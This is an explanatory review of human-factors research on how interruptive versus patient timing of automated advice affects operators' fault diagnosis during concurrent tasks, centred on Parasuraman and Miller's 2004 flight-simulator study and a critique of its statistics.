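# Interruptive and patient automation messages: how the timing of automated advice affects human diagnosis during concurrent tasks

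## Automated advice for a busy operator

An automated adviser can deliver the same advice as an interruptive or a patient message. An interruptive message arrives without warning in the middle of a person's task. A patient message is announced first or held until the person finishes the current step, and the system drops it if the person is already doing what it recommends. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, began studying the difference in the early 2000s with aircraft cockpits in mind. Designers of hospital software and AI assistants now face the same choice. The main concern is that even correct advice can make people worse at diagnosis, the work of finding out from outward signs what has gone wrong in an engine or a hospital patient.

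Suppose a pilot is steering by hand and pumping fuel between tanks when the pressure ratio of one engine, a measure of its thrust, begins to drift. An automated monitor detects the drift and displays a message on a screen. Parasuraman and Miller (2004), in *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, give a sample of such a message: the pressure ratio is nearing its yellow zone, the pilot should check it and compare the exhaust gas temperature, and engine 1 may have flamed out (its fuel has stopped burning). If the temperature has dropped along with the pressure ratio, a flame-out becomes more likely. If it has held steady, the pressure sensor may be at fault, and the pilot has to look elsewhere.

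Diagnosis of this kind is a sequence of queries. Each answer narrows the list of possible faults and helps determine the next query, so the pilot has to remember the earlier answers until the sequence ends. Meanwhile, the pilot must keep steering the aircraft and moving fuel. These are concurrent tasks, which one person must keep going over the same period, and looking at the engine display means looking away from them. Laboratories can reproduce the situation without an aircraft. According to the abstract of *The multi-attribute task battery for human operator workload and strategic behavior research* (1992), NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery gives people several tasks like those of a flight crew, records how well they do each one, and works with subjects who are not pilots.

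An adviser's reliability is the percentage of cases in which it names the right fault. This measure does not account for timing, so a correct message counts the same whether it reaches the pilot in level flight or halfway through a difficult turn.

Reliability matters to the pilot partly through trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Well-calibrated trust matches the machine's capability. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted an autopilot too much and did not take over even as it flew their Airbus A320 into the ground. Trust can also be too low, as it was among paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. In the engine case, too much trust means accepting "flame-out" without looking at the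 temperature, and too little means ignoring a good warning. Lee and See distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, because other factors come between the two. An operator may trust an aid and intend to use it but not have the time. This is common during concurrent tasks, so a pilot who ignores a message does not necessarily distrust its source.

### Four features of a message

Two messages with the same content and reliability can still differ in timing, wording, whether the user asked for them, and whether they block the user's work. Studies of automated advice often change several of these at once, which makes it hard to know what caused the result.

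Timing is when a message reaches a person relative to what that person is doing. It includes whether a warning comes first, and pacing, meaning who sets the speed of the steps. If the next instruction appears while the pilot is still reading the last gauge, the machine has set the pace. Timing depends heavily on the trigger, the event that makes a system produce its advice. In the cockpit, the trigger is a reading that crosses a limit, which can happen however busy the pilot is. Triggers based on the user's own actions can also produce advice at a bad time. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), a study of an AI helper for a computer game, one player complained that the helper gave feedback on every change, even when the player had not finished making changes.

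Advice can come at a good or bad moment whether or not the user asked for it. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) defines proactive assistance as inferring what users need and offering suggestions without an explicit prompt. The engine monitor is proactive in this sense, and few pilots would want it otherwise, since a person who has not noticed a fault cannot ask about it. Even requested advice can come at a bad moment, for instance when the answer takes so long that the user has moved on to something else.

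A message blocks work if the user must deal with it before continuing. Hospital record systems often use a window that covers the order a doctor is writing and stays there until the doctor responds. A passive alert is a notice the user may ignore, such as a line of text at the edge of an engine display, which a pilot can leave unread while flying. Some alerts fall between the two. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people who use or manage such alerts at a Boston hospital. The clinicians among them wanted how much an alert interrupts their work to depend on how serious the danger is. One would accept having to respond before moving on when the safety risk was high. Another preferred flags, which keep the information in view and let the work continue.

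Wording covers a message's tone, directness and specificity. "Check the exhaust temperature" and "you may wish to check the exhaust temperature" request the same action with different degrees of directness. Lee and See cite research in which computers that used firm phrases tended to appeal to dominant users and computers that used tentative phrases to submissive ones, so the best wording may depend on the user. Timing can also change how useful a message is. An instruction to check the temperature is useful before the pilot has opened that display. If it arrives a second later, when the display is open, it is a redundant message, meaning a correct message that tells people something they already know or to do something they are already doing.

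Two fields use the word "interruptive" for different features of a message. In flight-simulator research it refers to bad timing, when a message comes without warning in the middle of a task. In hospital research it refers to blocking, and Khan and Schnipper define interruptive alerts as pop-ups that require the user to act or acknowledge. A pilot can therefore be free to ignore an interruptive cockpit message, while an interruptive hospital pop-up can appear at the right moment, as the doctor is about to sign a dangerous order. Evidence from a hospital trial that pop-ups are effective does not show that bad timing is harmless. Alert fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from receiving too many alerts or too many useless ones, is not by itself evidence that any particular alert came at the wrong time.

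### Where the idea of machine etiquette came from

The idea that good information can be a bad contribution predates automated advice. In *Logic and Conversation*, based on lectures he gave at Harvard in 1967, Grice (1975) sought to explain how listeners understand more than a speaker literally says. He proposed that people treat talk as a joint effort and expect each remark to be what the purpose of the exchange requires "at the stage at which it occurs". Under his four groups of maxims, speakers should give as much information as the purpose needs and no more (Quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (Manner).

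Grice thought the same expectations governed practical help, and his example is close to the pilot's case. Someone mixing ingredients for a cake does not expect a helper to hand over an oven cloth, though the cloth would be welcome later. Grice also expected a partner to act with "reasonable dispatch", so a helper who waits too long fails as well.

Grice was less sure about surplus information. He wrote that it might only waste time, or it might mislead, because hearers look for some point in the excess. For example, a pilot who reads an instruction to open the temperature display when it is already open may well wonder whether something new has happened. Grice put "Be polite" in a different class, among social and moral maxims that people also observe but that do not belong specially to the exchange of information. On his scheme, a badly timed remark is therefore uncooperative even when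 it is worded politely.

Aviation engineers approached the problem through workload. In the 1980s the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded the Pilot's Associate, which *The Pilot's Associate* (1987) describes as a network of cooperating expert systems (programs that encode specialists' knowledge) to help a pilot manage information and control the aircraft. Its developers began by agreeing on ten commandments for its behaviour. *Rules of Etiquette* (Miller, 2000) reports that these were summarized as two rules: the pilot is always in charge, and controlling the associate must take less effort than it saves.

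Technically sound aids can break the effort rule. In a laboratory simulation described in Kirlik (1991), *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*, one person flew a scout helicopter and also typed commands to four other aircraft. The designers expected people to switch on the autopilot before typing and take back the controls afterwards, but none of the five one-person crews did so. Two left the autopilot on almost all the time, one hardly used it, and two switched it on and off in a pattern unrelated to typing. Engaging the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds and most typing sessions lasted only 5 to 15, so engaging it could take between a third and twice the time it was meant to free. Kirlik's mathematical model of the task suggested that many of the subjects may have been right to leave the aid alone. The study had very few crews, and an autopilot does not give advice.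 However, reading a message and working out whether it applies also takes time, and a pilot in the middle of a diagnosis spends that time whether or not the message helps.

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, put losses of this sort into a decision rule. His test program, LookOut, scanned the email a person was reading and estimated the probability *p* that the person wanted to schedule a meeting. The rule compares the expected value of stepping in with that of doing nothing. If *B* is what the user gains from help they want, and *C* is what they lose from help they do not want, stepping in is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*). If the loss and the gain are equal, the program should act once *p* passes one half. If the user is busy and loses four times as much from an unwanted offer as they gain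 from a wanted one, the threshold rises to 0.8. The probability in this rule concerns what the user wants, which reliability does not measure. Horvitz also advised designers to weigh the benefit of waiting for a less distracting moment, and said he had aimed for the sensibility of an "intuitive, courteous butler" who gets out of the way when the user is too busy to answer.

Christopher Miller, an engineer at Honeywell, had the same problem with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year, $80 million US Army programme to build a similar system for helicopters. Miller recalled in a later book chapter that pilots thought the early versions offered help far more readily than necessary. He had noticed that human crews spent nearly a third of their time telling each other what they intended to do, so the designers added a small panel that showed the system's estimate of the crew's current tasks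 and had buttons for correcting it. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller and Hannen, 1999) describes a simulator test in which most of the eight pilots found the panel of considerable use, although the system sometimes misread their intentions. All eight left the system's display management on, though they could have turned it off. The test compared the whole associate with simpler automation, so it cannot show how much the panel contributed to the pilots' favourable view of the system.

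Miller turned this experience into rules in 2000, in a paper for a symposium on adaptive interfaces, software that decides for itself what to show a user and when. He called the list a "wild stab" and offered no data for it. A system should make many correct moves for every mistake, be very easy to override, get out of the way when it is wrong, and not make the same mistake twice. It should not show off or repeat what the user already knows, least of all what it has just told them, and it should be cute only when that helps the conversation. It should also explain what it is doing and why, allow for differences between users, and send information through several channels at once, though this last rule is in some tension with the warning against repetition. Timing gets no rule of its own, which is odd because Miller was complaining about systems that decide for themselves when a person needs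 information, and he mocked Microsoft's loathed paper clip assistant.

The term automation etiquette came from this work. It refers to people's expectations of how machines should behave, including when and how they should speak. Parasuraman and Miller define etiquette more broadly than courtesy, as the behaviours that a setting prescribes or forbids, which let people read meaning and intent into what others do. They add in a footnote that it might be more accurate to say that users perceive etiquette than that a machine exhibits it.

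There were good reasons to doubt that these ideas applied to an engine monitor. Grice wrote about human conversation, and Horvitz about people reading email, who lose little when an offer of help comes at a bad time. Parasuraman and Miller granted that courtesy might be irrelevant on a flight deck, or mean something quite different there, and that too much politeness in critical work can be stilted and frustrating. Pilots might want only the right answer and not care how it arrives. Parasuraman and Miller's flight-simulator experiment, published in 2004, was a first attempt to find out whether a machine's behavior toward its user matters when it has no face or voice and the work is dangerous.

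## The 2004 flight-simulator experiment

Raja Parasuraman of the Catholic University of America and Christopher Miller, then at Smart Information Flow Technologies, published their experiment in April 2004 in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* is only five pages long and also discusses a cruise ship's grounding and pilots' distrust of an early collision alarm. They wanted to find out whether good timing could make up for an aid that was often wrong, and whether bad timing could cancel the advantage of one that was usually right. They called their results preliminary.

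Parasuraman and Miller tested sixteen people on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. Some were general aviation pilots, who fly outside the airlines and the armed forces, and the rest were not pilots. Everyone steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand throughout, which kept them about as busy as the operator of a real high-risk system. They had help only with the engines, from an aid modelled on the engine display and alerting system of modern airliners. The aid monitored the readings, detected possible faults, and indicated when to look and what to examine. The participant then queried the engine display and made the diagnosis.

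The aid gave correct advice on 6 of every 10 malfunctions in the low-reliability condition and 8 of every 10 in the high-reliability condition. Combining these two levels with two message styles produced four conditions. Parasuraman and Miller do not describe the incorrect advice, although its form could matter. The pilot has to find a fault alone if the aid misses it, but uses up a query and may be led toward a false answer if the aid points to the wrong gauge.

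### The two message styles

Out of all the behaviour that people might count as a machine's manners, Parasuraman and Miller chose to vary timing, because even a primitive machine with nothing but a text display can do it well or badly. The patient aid followed three rules:

- It gave a five-second warning before it offered advice.
- It offered no advice if the participant was already making the query it would have recommended.
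- It did not issue a new query until the participant had finished the current one.

The interruptive aid, by contrast, gave advice without warning, did so even when the participant was already querying the engine display, and prompted the participant to make the next query before they had finished the current one.

The table follows one fault, the possible flame-out described earlier, under each style. The times are illustrative except for the five-second warning.

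| Seconds after the fault appears | Interruptive aid | Patient aid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The participant is correcting a turn. Advice to check the pressure ratio appears without warning. | The participant is correcting a turn. A warning appears that advice is coming. |
| 5 | The participant has left the turn half corrected and is reading the pressure ratio. | The participant has finished the turn. Advice to check the pressure ratio appears. |
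| 7 | Advice to check the pressure ratio appears again. | The participant is reading the pressure ratio. The aid displays nothing new. |
| 9 | Advice to check the exhaust temperature appears, though the participant is still working on the pressure ratio. | The participant is still reading. The aid displays nothing new. |
| 12 | The participant finishes with the pressure ratio and turns to the temperature, having read two extra messages on the way. | The participant finishes with the pressure ratio. The aid can now suggest the temperature. |

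Both versions of the aid recommend the same two checks in the same order. If the participant on the right had opened the pressure display unprompted after three seconds, the patient aid would have skipped its first message.

The patient aid's first advice comes five seconds late. This delay matters little for a slow drift, but some faults leave a pilot less time. Parasuraman and Miller report how many diagnoses were correct but not how long they took, so their results cannot show whether the delay did any harm.

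### Results

As expected, participants diagnosed significantly more faults correctly with the 80% reliable aid than with the 60% reliable aid (p < 0.01). A p value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the factor being tested had no effect. Patient messages also raised the percentage of correct diagnoses (p < 0.05), and Parasuraman and Miller report that this held regardless of reliability. Participants scored highest with the aid that was both patient and 80% reliable.

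More surprisingly, participants did almost as well with a patient aid that was 60% reliable as with an interruptive aid that was 80% reliable, and the difference was not statistically significant. In this simulator, then, making the interruptive 60% aid patient helped diagnosis about as much as raising its reliability to 80%, which would halve its errors from four in ten to two in ten. Changing the timing could also be much easier, since it may need only a few lines of code, whereas a more accurate fault detector may take years of work.

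The statistics are too weak to establish that rate. A non-significant difference means that the data do not rule out equality, and with only sixteen people, they are also compatible with a wide range of other differences. For example, if every participant used both aids, scores averaged 3 percentage points lower with the patient 60% aid, and the gap between a person's two scores had a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from 11 points worse to 5 points better. This interval is the range of true differences that fits the data reasonably well. The test would find no significant difference even if the patient aid led to 11 fewer correct diagnoses in every hundred, which would make it a poor substitute for the more reliable one. To show that the aids were equivalent, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand what difference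 was negligible, and then show that the whole interval fell inside that margin.

The researchers also report a p value under 0.05 for the claim that timing was powerful enough to overcome low reliability, but they don't say which comparison it refers to. The percentages for the four conditions appear only in a chart. The text doesn't include standard deviations, the number of pilots among the sixteen participants, or how the researchers assigned participants to conditions.

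How much we can learn from the p values depends on how people were assigned to the two styles. If all sixteen people used both styles, the average difference between a person's two scores had to reach about 0.53 standard deviations of those differences to be significant at the 5% level. If eight people used each style, the gap between the groups had to reach about 1.07 standard deviations of the scores themselves, because differences in skill between people would add noise to the comparison. Either way, only a fairly large observed effect could be significant. Small experiments that find a significant effect therefore tend to overestimate it, and the true benefit of patient timing may well be smaller than the chart shows.

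Parasuraman and Miller do not report how well participants performed the other two tasks, steering and fuel management. Participants may have made more correct diagnoses by neglecting those tasks. Alternatively, their steering may have improved because the five-second warning let them finish a manoeuvre before they looked at the engines. Steering scores could distinguish between these possibilities, and an improvement would considerably strengthen the case for patient messages.

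Guyton (2021), in *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, a master's thesis at Clemson University, also points out that the 2004 experiment used only a high-stakes task, which leaves everyday software untested, and did not examine workload. Guyton thinks it plausible that the effect of the aid's etiquette depends on workload. This seems right for timing in particular, because a participant who only had to watch the engines would have no other task to finish and would lose little by attending to the advice at once.

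### Trust ratings and actual use

Participants also rated their trust in the aid, and the ratings followed the same pattern as the diagnoses. High reliability and patient messages each raised trust significantly. Parasuraman and Miller had proposed trust as a leading candidate for what links a machine's etiquette to people's use of it. They reasoned that when a machine is too complicated to understand fully, people may judge it partly by how pleasant it is to deal with and whether it behaves like someone they would trust.

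If that is what happened, it has a worrying side, because a patient 60% aid is wrong as often as an interruptive 60% aid and deserves no more trust. Parasuraman and Miller foresaw part of this objection. They wrote that some readers might find it disturbing that engineers could skip the hard work on accuracy as long as the machine "puts on a nice face". They answered that the aid that was both reliable and well mannered still produced the best performance and the highest trust. This is a good reason to keep improving accuracy, but it does not settle whether patient timing makes people more likely to believe wrong advice.

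The overall score could hide such an effect. At 60% reliability, it is 0.6 times people's accuracy on faults where the advice is right, plus 0.4 times their accuracy on faults where it is wrong. Suppose these accuracies are 80% and 40% with interruptive messages, for an overall score of 64%. If people follow the aid more readily with patient messages, the accuracies might become 95% and 30%. The overall score would then rise to 69%, even though people would miss more of the faults where the advice is wrong. Those faults may matter most, because pilots most need independent judgement when the advice is wrong. Parasuraman and Miller do not report the two kinds of fault separately.

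They also wrote that their results gave initial evidence about "usage decisions", but they did not report how often participants followed the advice. Trust ratings could stand in for that measure if people who report more trust also use automation more. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested this at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory with a later version of the same simulator. Seventeen Army aviators, averaging nearly 2,200 flight hours, each completed four trials of about five minutes. They tracked a target, managed resources, monitored systems and handled communications at the same time.

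In this version, automation could take over any of the tasks. Aviators could switch it on unprompted or in response to a prompt, which appeared when performance on a task fell below a threshold. Before they started, the aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general readiness to trust technology, and after each trial they filled in another about their trust in this automation.

Aviators who were more inclined to trust technology in general also gave this automation higher ratings. But neither questionnaire predicted how long they kept the automation on, whether they switched it on themselves, or whether they accepted a prompt (the lowest p value was 0.386). Workload did predict acceptance. The average workload rating on the simulator's sliding scale was 20.78 where aviators followed prompts and 15.85 where they did not. Use of the automation did not differ significantly between 70%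 and 90% reliability. Ranes and colleagues suggest that aviators may have found both levels good enough, and the five-minute trials also gave them little time to notice the difference.

This study is about as small as the 2004 one, so its null results call for the same caution. With one trust score for each of 17 people, a correlation between trust and use has to reach about 0.48 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could have missed a moderate one. Use also differed between the studies, because the Army's automation carried out a task, whereas the 2004 aid advised people on where to look and left the work to them. An aviator who hands over the steering takes a different risk from one who reads advice and checks it against a gauge.

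Even so, the Army results make it unsafe to treat the 2004 trust ratings as evidence about behaviour. The ratings may show only that participants preferred the patient aid. The argument has to rest on the diagnoses, which record what participants did. The workload finding also suggests another reason a busy operator might follow a message, which is that accepting it takes less effort than working out the answer. This reason would apply even when the advice is wrong.

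The aviators switched automation on unprompted in 59 of 68 trials for resource management and 51 for tracking, but in only 24 for system monitoring. In the 2004 experiment, Parasuraman and Miller's participants had to do the closest equivalents of the first two tasks, fuel management and steering, by hand. Automation that the aviators had switched on themselves was also more strongly associated with long use than automation they had accepted after a prompt. Ranes and colleagues take this as a sign that people value control. Part of the reason could be that the prompt appeared only after performance had slipped, when less of the trial remained.

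### Separating the three rules

The patient and interruptive aids differed in three rules at once, so the main experiment cannot show which of them produced the effect. Any one could plausibly account for all of it. The warning gave participants five seconds to reach a good stopping point, but it may also have told them five seconds early that something was wrong. Dropping redundant messages removed some badly timed text and also reduced the total amount participants had to read. Waiting for the current query to end let participants control the pacing. A full test would try all eight combinations of the three rules at both levels of reliability, which would require sixteen conditions in a study that had sixteen participants.

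Participants' comments in interviews after the sessions offer some clues. One said of the interruptive aid, "I hated it when it kept interrupting me", complaining that this happened in the middle of a diagnosis. Another wished that the computer would wait before asking the next question. A participant who had used the patient aid liked that "it came on when I needed it but not at other times". These remarks are about advice given during a query and how soon the next query came. Parasuraman and Miller quote nobody who missed the five-second warning, but they quote only four comments in all, and people often misjudge what has affected their performance.

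Any interruption can be expected to hurt performance, so the researchers ran a control group of four people to test whether interruption alone could explain the result. The messages in this group were a general reminder that flying the aircraft was important but that the participant should not forget to check the engines. In the non-intrusive version, the reminder came after a warning and never during a diagnosis. In the intrusive version, it came without warning, whatever the participant was doing. Diagnosis and trust were again significantly better with the more reliable aid, but intrusiveness had no significant effect on either.

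Parasuraman and Miller attributed the harm in the main experiment to what they called rudeness, not to interruption alone. By rudeness they meant redundant instructions about the current task, which made participants feel they were being told to hurry up. They supposed that the general reminders were easier to ignore.

Four people are too few to support that conclusion. Suppose each of them experienced both versions of the reminder. The standard test for such data, the paired *t*-test, divides the average difference between a person's two scores by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of people. The result has to exceed a critical value that depends on the size of the sample. For significance at the 5% level:

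- With 4 people the critical value is 3.18, so the average difference must be at least 3.18 ÷ √4, or about 1.6 standard deviations.
- With 16 people the critical value is 2.13, so the average difference must be at least 2.13 ÷ √16, or about 0.53 standard deviations.

An effect therefore had to be three times as large in the control group as in the main group to reach statistical significance. If the true effect of intrusiveness were 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call large, an experiment would detect it about 85% of the time with sixteen people and about 21% with four. If instead two of the four people received only intrusive reminders and the other two only non-intrusive ones, the difference between the pairs would have to exceed 4.3 standard deviations of the scores, making the test almost useless.

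Four people were enough to reveal the effect of reliability, which should be large and consistent because a more reliable aid gives every participant better information on two more faults in every ten. A group that small could still miss a moderate effect of timing.

The researchers also report no direct test of the difference between the two effects, which they needed to show that specific messages do more damage than general ones. One group can have a significant result and the other a non-significant one even when bad timing harms both. For example, if bad timing lowered scores by 0.6 standard deviations in the main group and by 0.4 in the control group, only the main result would be significant, even though the harm in the control group was two-thirds as great.

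The control condition is also hard to interpret because Parasuraman and Miller do not say when its four participants received advice about particular faults. They must have received such advice as well as the general reminders, because reliability affected their diagnoses and a general reminder cannot be right or wrong about a fault. If the advice never interrupted them, the control group shows that an occasional reminder does little harm to people whose aid is otherwise patient. If the advice interrupted them in both versions, those interruptions might have hidden any effect of the reminders.

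Their explanation may still be correct. An instruction to open the temperature display demands more of someone reading the pressure ratio than a reminder to keep an eye on the engines, because the person might have to act on it. But unlike the original messages, the general reminders didn't mention a gauge, suggest a next step, or give a specific instruction that a participant might already be following. A better control would keep the specific advice, remove the redundant messages, and vary only when the rest arrived.

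One of the researchers later drew the same conclusion from a different comparison. *The Social Brain* (De Visser and Parasuraman, 2010), a chapter of Hayes and Miller's *Human-Computer Etiquette*, reports that a study with simulated drones found an almost identical effect on trust. It adds that interruption as such could not explain the benefit of good etiquette, because people who received neutral interruptions trusted the automation less than people in the good-etiquette conditions did. This evidence does not support the conclusion well, because the same difference would appear if interruption alone lowered trust. To rule out interruption as the cause, neutral interruptions would have to leave trust as high as patient messages do, or at least clearly higher than rude ones do.

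The chapter's comparison reveals another gap in the 2004 design, which had no condition without an aid. Participants did better with patient messages than with interruptive ones, but the experiment cannot show whether interruptive advice was worse than no advice, or whether it helped less than it might have.

Parasuraman and Miller's rules for the interruptive and patient styles concern only when messages appeared, and they mention no difference in wording. The sample message contains a "please", and nothing in the article suggests that the interruptive aid left it out. Later writers have nevertheless tended to describe the experiment as a study of politeness. Guyton calls the two aids polite and rude, as do Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, a study of chatbots. Parasuraman and Miller encouraged this by writing that the best aid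 gave its advice "in a polite and friendly manner". Whether courteous phrasing improves diagnosis is a separate question, and Pak and colleagues note that later attempts to reproduce etiquette's benefits for trust have had mixed results.

Pak and colleagues also say that the 2004 article did not explain the improvement in performance. This is slightly unfair, since Parasuraman and Miller did identify the messages they thought were responsible. But they did not explain how an instruction that a pilot is already following, and could apparently ignore, leads the pilot to misdiagnose an engine.

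## How a correct message can disrupt a diagnosis

A needless instruction takes only a second or two to read, but it could still lead a pilot to misdiagnose an engine in at least five ways. The message may make pilots lose their place in the sequence of queries, draw their eyes from the gauges, take effort to recognize as redundant, hurry them past the evidence, or annoy them so much that they stop using a good aid. Designers need to know which of these matter, because the remedies differ. For instance, a warning may help pilots keep their place, but it will not help much if the aid then requires answers too quickly.

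### Losing one's place

The most detailed account concerns memory. Early models of problem solving kept a person's goals in a stack, a list that returns the newest item first and never loses anything. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argued that people have no such list. In their theory, an intention such as "check the exhaust temperature next" is an ordinary memory that fades like any other. Each goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal at a given moment directs what the person does. Activation depends on how often and how recently the person has used the goal:

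activation = ln(*n*/√*T*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, *n* is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind, and *T* is the number of seconds since they formed it. Concentrating on a goal raises *n* quickly. When attention moves elsewhere, *T* keeps growing while *n* stays the same, so activation falls.

Suppose a pilot decides to check the exhaust temperature next and concentrates on that goal for two seconds. Altmann and Trafton assume that people can bring a goal to mind about ten times a second, so *n* is 20, *T* is 2, and activation is ln(20/√2), or 2.65. A message then takes up the pilot's next ten seconds, so *T* rises to 12 and activation falls to ln(20/√12), or 1.75. If the pilot spent the last of those ten seconds forming a new goal, to look at a different gauge, that goal has an *n* of 10, a *T* of 1 and an activation of 2.30. Because the new goal is more active,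 the pilot looks at the wrong gauge or has to work out the sequence again.

Seeing a cue associated with the old goal can bring it back by adding to its activation. In this example, if a glimpse of the temperature dial added 1.0, the old goal's activation would rise to 2.75 and the pilot would return to it. This works only if the pilot had the dial and the goal in mind together before the interruption. Activation also fluctuates at random, so the pilot does not always pursue the stronger goal.

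According to the theory, redundant instructions in the 2004 experiment, which told pilots to do what they were already doing, should have done little harm, because they mentioned the current goal and so acted as cues. Premature instructions to make the next query should have done more harm, because they strengthened a rival goal. Parasuraman and Miller, however, attribute most of the harm to the redundant instructions.

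Researchers still use the theory. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) extended it to remembering to do something later. Its predictions about time have held up fairly well. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people without warning as they solved simple Tower of London problems, puzzles that require a planned series of moves. People needed extra time to recover the goal, and more when the interruption was longer or more complex. Altmann and Trafton (2007) found that responses kept getting faster for about 15 seconds after an interruption. If an interruptive aid sends messages every few seconds, a pilot may never fully recover from one before the next appears.

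Slow recovery alone does not produce a wrong diagnosis. The best evidence that very short interruptions cause errors comes from *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014). In the experiment, 300 students repeated a cycle of seven steps, one for each letter of the word UNRAVEL. At U, for example, they judged whether a character was underlined or in italics, and at N whether a letter was near to or far from the start of the alphabet. Every display contained the material for all seven steps, so students had to remember which one was due. After about every six steps, a box replaced the task, and students had to type a few characters into it before continuing.

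| Interruption | Average length | Wrong step chosen just after it | Wrong step chosen at other times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing four characters | 4.4 seconds | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| Typing two characters | 2.8 seconds | 4.3% | 2.0% |

At the rates in the upper row, a pilot interrupted three times during one diagnosis would have a 16% chance of misplacing at least one step, compared with 5% for three uninterrupted steps. A misplaced step does not necessarily ruin a diagnosis, since the pilot may notice it or may only repeat a check.

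When the students chose the right step, they performed it as accurately after an interruption as at other times, so they had not become careless in general. They also hardly hesitated. Their first response took 3.04 seconds after the longer interruptions, compared with the usual 2.73, and was no slower than usual after the shorter ones. Similarly, a pilot could read a gauge correctly at the wrong point in the sequence without sensing a mistake.

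Fading alone cannot explain these errors, because the shorter interruptions took no longer than an ordinary step. Altmann and colleagues suggest that attending to one step passes activation on to the next, and that an interruption stops this. If so, even a brief message can disrupt a pilot's diagnosis if it takes their attention away completely.

A text message on an engine display might not have that effect. The students had to stop and type, while a pilot can glance at a message and carry on. The pilot also has a display to consult. Altmann and colleagues note that most earlier studies found slower work after interruptions but no more errors. They add that many of those studies had richer displays, which may have let people take the time to work out where they were. In a cockpit, then, losing one's place might slow a diagnosis more than it reduces accuracy, and Parasuraman and Miller reported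 only accuracy.

### What a warning buys

If a message disrupts diagnosis by making people lose their place, a warning should help, because it gives them time to store their goal in memory before they switch tasks. *Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (Trafton, Altmann and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes two periods. The interruption lag is the time between the warning and the moment the person turns to the interruption. The resumption lag is the time the person needs to pick up the original task after the interruption. A longer interruption lag should shorten the resumption lag.

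In the experiment, 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory planned tank missions on a computer. Ten times in each of three 20-minute sessions, the computer switched them for about half a minute to classifying aircraft and missile sites on a radar-like screen. Eight people got a warning eight seconds before each switch, and nine got none. The warning was a small flashing window with a pair of eyes in it. It froze the mouse and keyboard, so people could prepare but could not finish what they were doing. To make the missions harder to resume, the software moved the cursor to a corner of the screen and deactivated all the windows before people returned.

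Participants thought aloud, so the researchers could count how often they prepared for an interruption. Those who received a warning prepared for an average of 13.5 of their 30 interruptions, compared with 3.1 for those who didn't, though no one had been told to prepare. Of the remarks that showed preparation, 62% were about what to do next, and the rest were about what the participant had just been doing.

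In the first session, the eight-second warning saved people about four seconds when they returned to the task. It made no significant difference in the second and third sessions, because people without a warning had learned to resume faster. Trafton and colleagues suggested that a warning of one or two seconds should work equally well, but they did not test this. In their pilot tests, a countdown seemed to hold people's attention and keep them from preparing, so a warning can itself become an interruption.

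The activation formula shows why a short warning might be enough. For a ten-second interruption, one second of preparation leaves the goal with an activation of 1.10 when the pilot returns, two seconds with 1.75, and five seconds with 2.56. Each extra second adds less than the one before, with gains of 0.65 for the second, 0.37 for the third, 0.25 for the fourth and 0.19 for the fifth. Trafton and colleagues consider the formula reasonable for periods of up to a few tens of seconds, which covers these durations.

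By this reasoning, the five-second warning in the 2004 experiment was longer than memory required. It may have had another use, since Parasuraman and Miller's participants could keep flying during the five seconds. Finishing a turn is better than memorizing it well, because the pilot then has nothing to remember about it. However, if the advice interrupts steering, the warning directly benefits only the steering, and Parasuraman and Miller did not report steering performance. The warning could improve the diagnosis indirectly, for instance because the pilot reaches the engine display with less on their mind.

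### Competition for the same eyes and words

A message can also interfere while the pilot is reading it. Wickens (2008), in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, reviews a theory that he developed partly from studies of voice technology in cockpits. People do not have a single supply of attention, he argues, but several, and two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same ones. The theory makes four distinctions:

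- **Stage:** perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out an action.
- **Code:** spatial material uses different resources from words.
- **Sense:** hearing uses different resources from sight.
- **Visual channel:** focal vision picks out fine detail, such as text and symbols. Ambient vision takes in the whole visual field and handles movement and orientation.

Wickens turns this into a rough score from 0 to 8. Each task adds 0 points if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The pair gets one more point for each of the four distinctions on which both tasks need the same resource.

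When an easy text message arrives while a pilot is reading a dial as part of a difficult diagnosis, the two tasks have a combined demand of 3. Both also require perception, sight and focal vision, which adds 3 for a total of 6. They differ in code, because the dial is spatial and the text is verbal. If the gauge shows digits instead, reading it probably needs verbal resources as well, which raises the total to 7. A spoken message heard while reading the dial would share only the perceptual stage, for a total of 4. Steering conflicts less with text than diagnosis does, insofar as the pilot can steer by ambient vision and the hand movements belong to a different stage.

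In a driving simulator test, Wickens and a colleague combined three levels of road difficulty with three ways of presenting a second task. The scores accounted for 98% of the variance in drivers' responses to hazards and 92% of the variance in the second task. These figures are less impressive than they look because there were only nine conditions to fit. The scores did not predict how well drivers stayed in lane. Wickens thinks drivers prioritized lane-keeping and used ambient vision to manage it while looking down. If pilots likewise prioritize steering, any overload will mostly impair the engine diagnosis.

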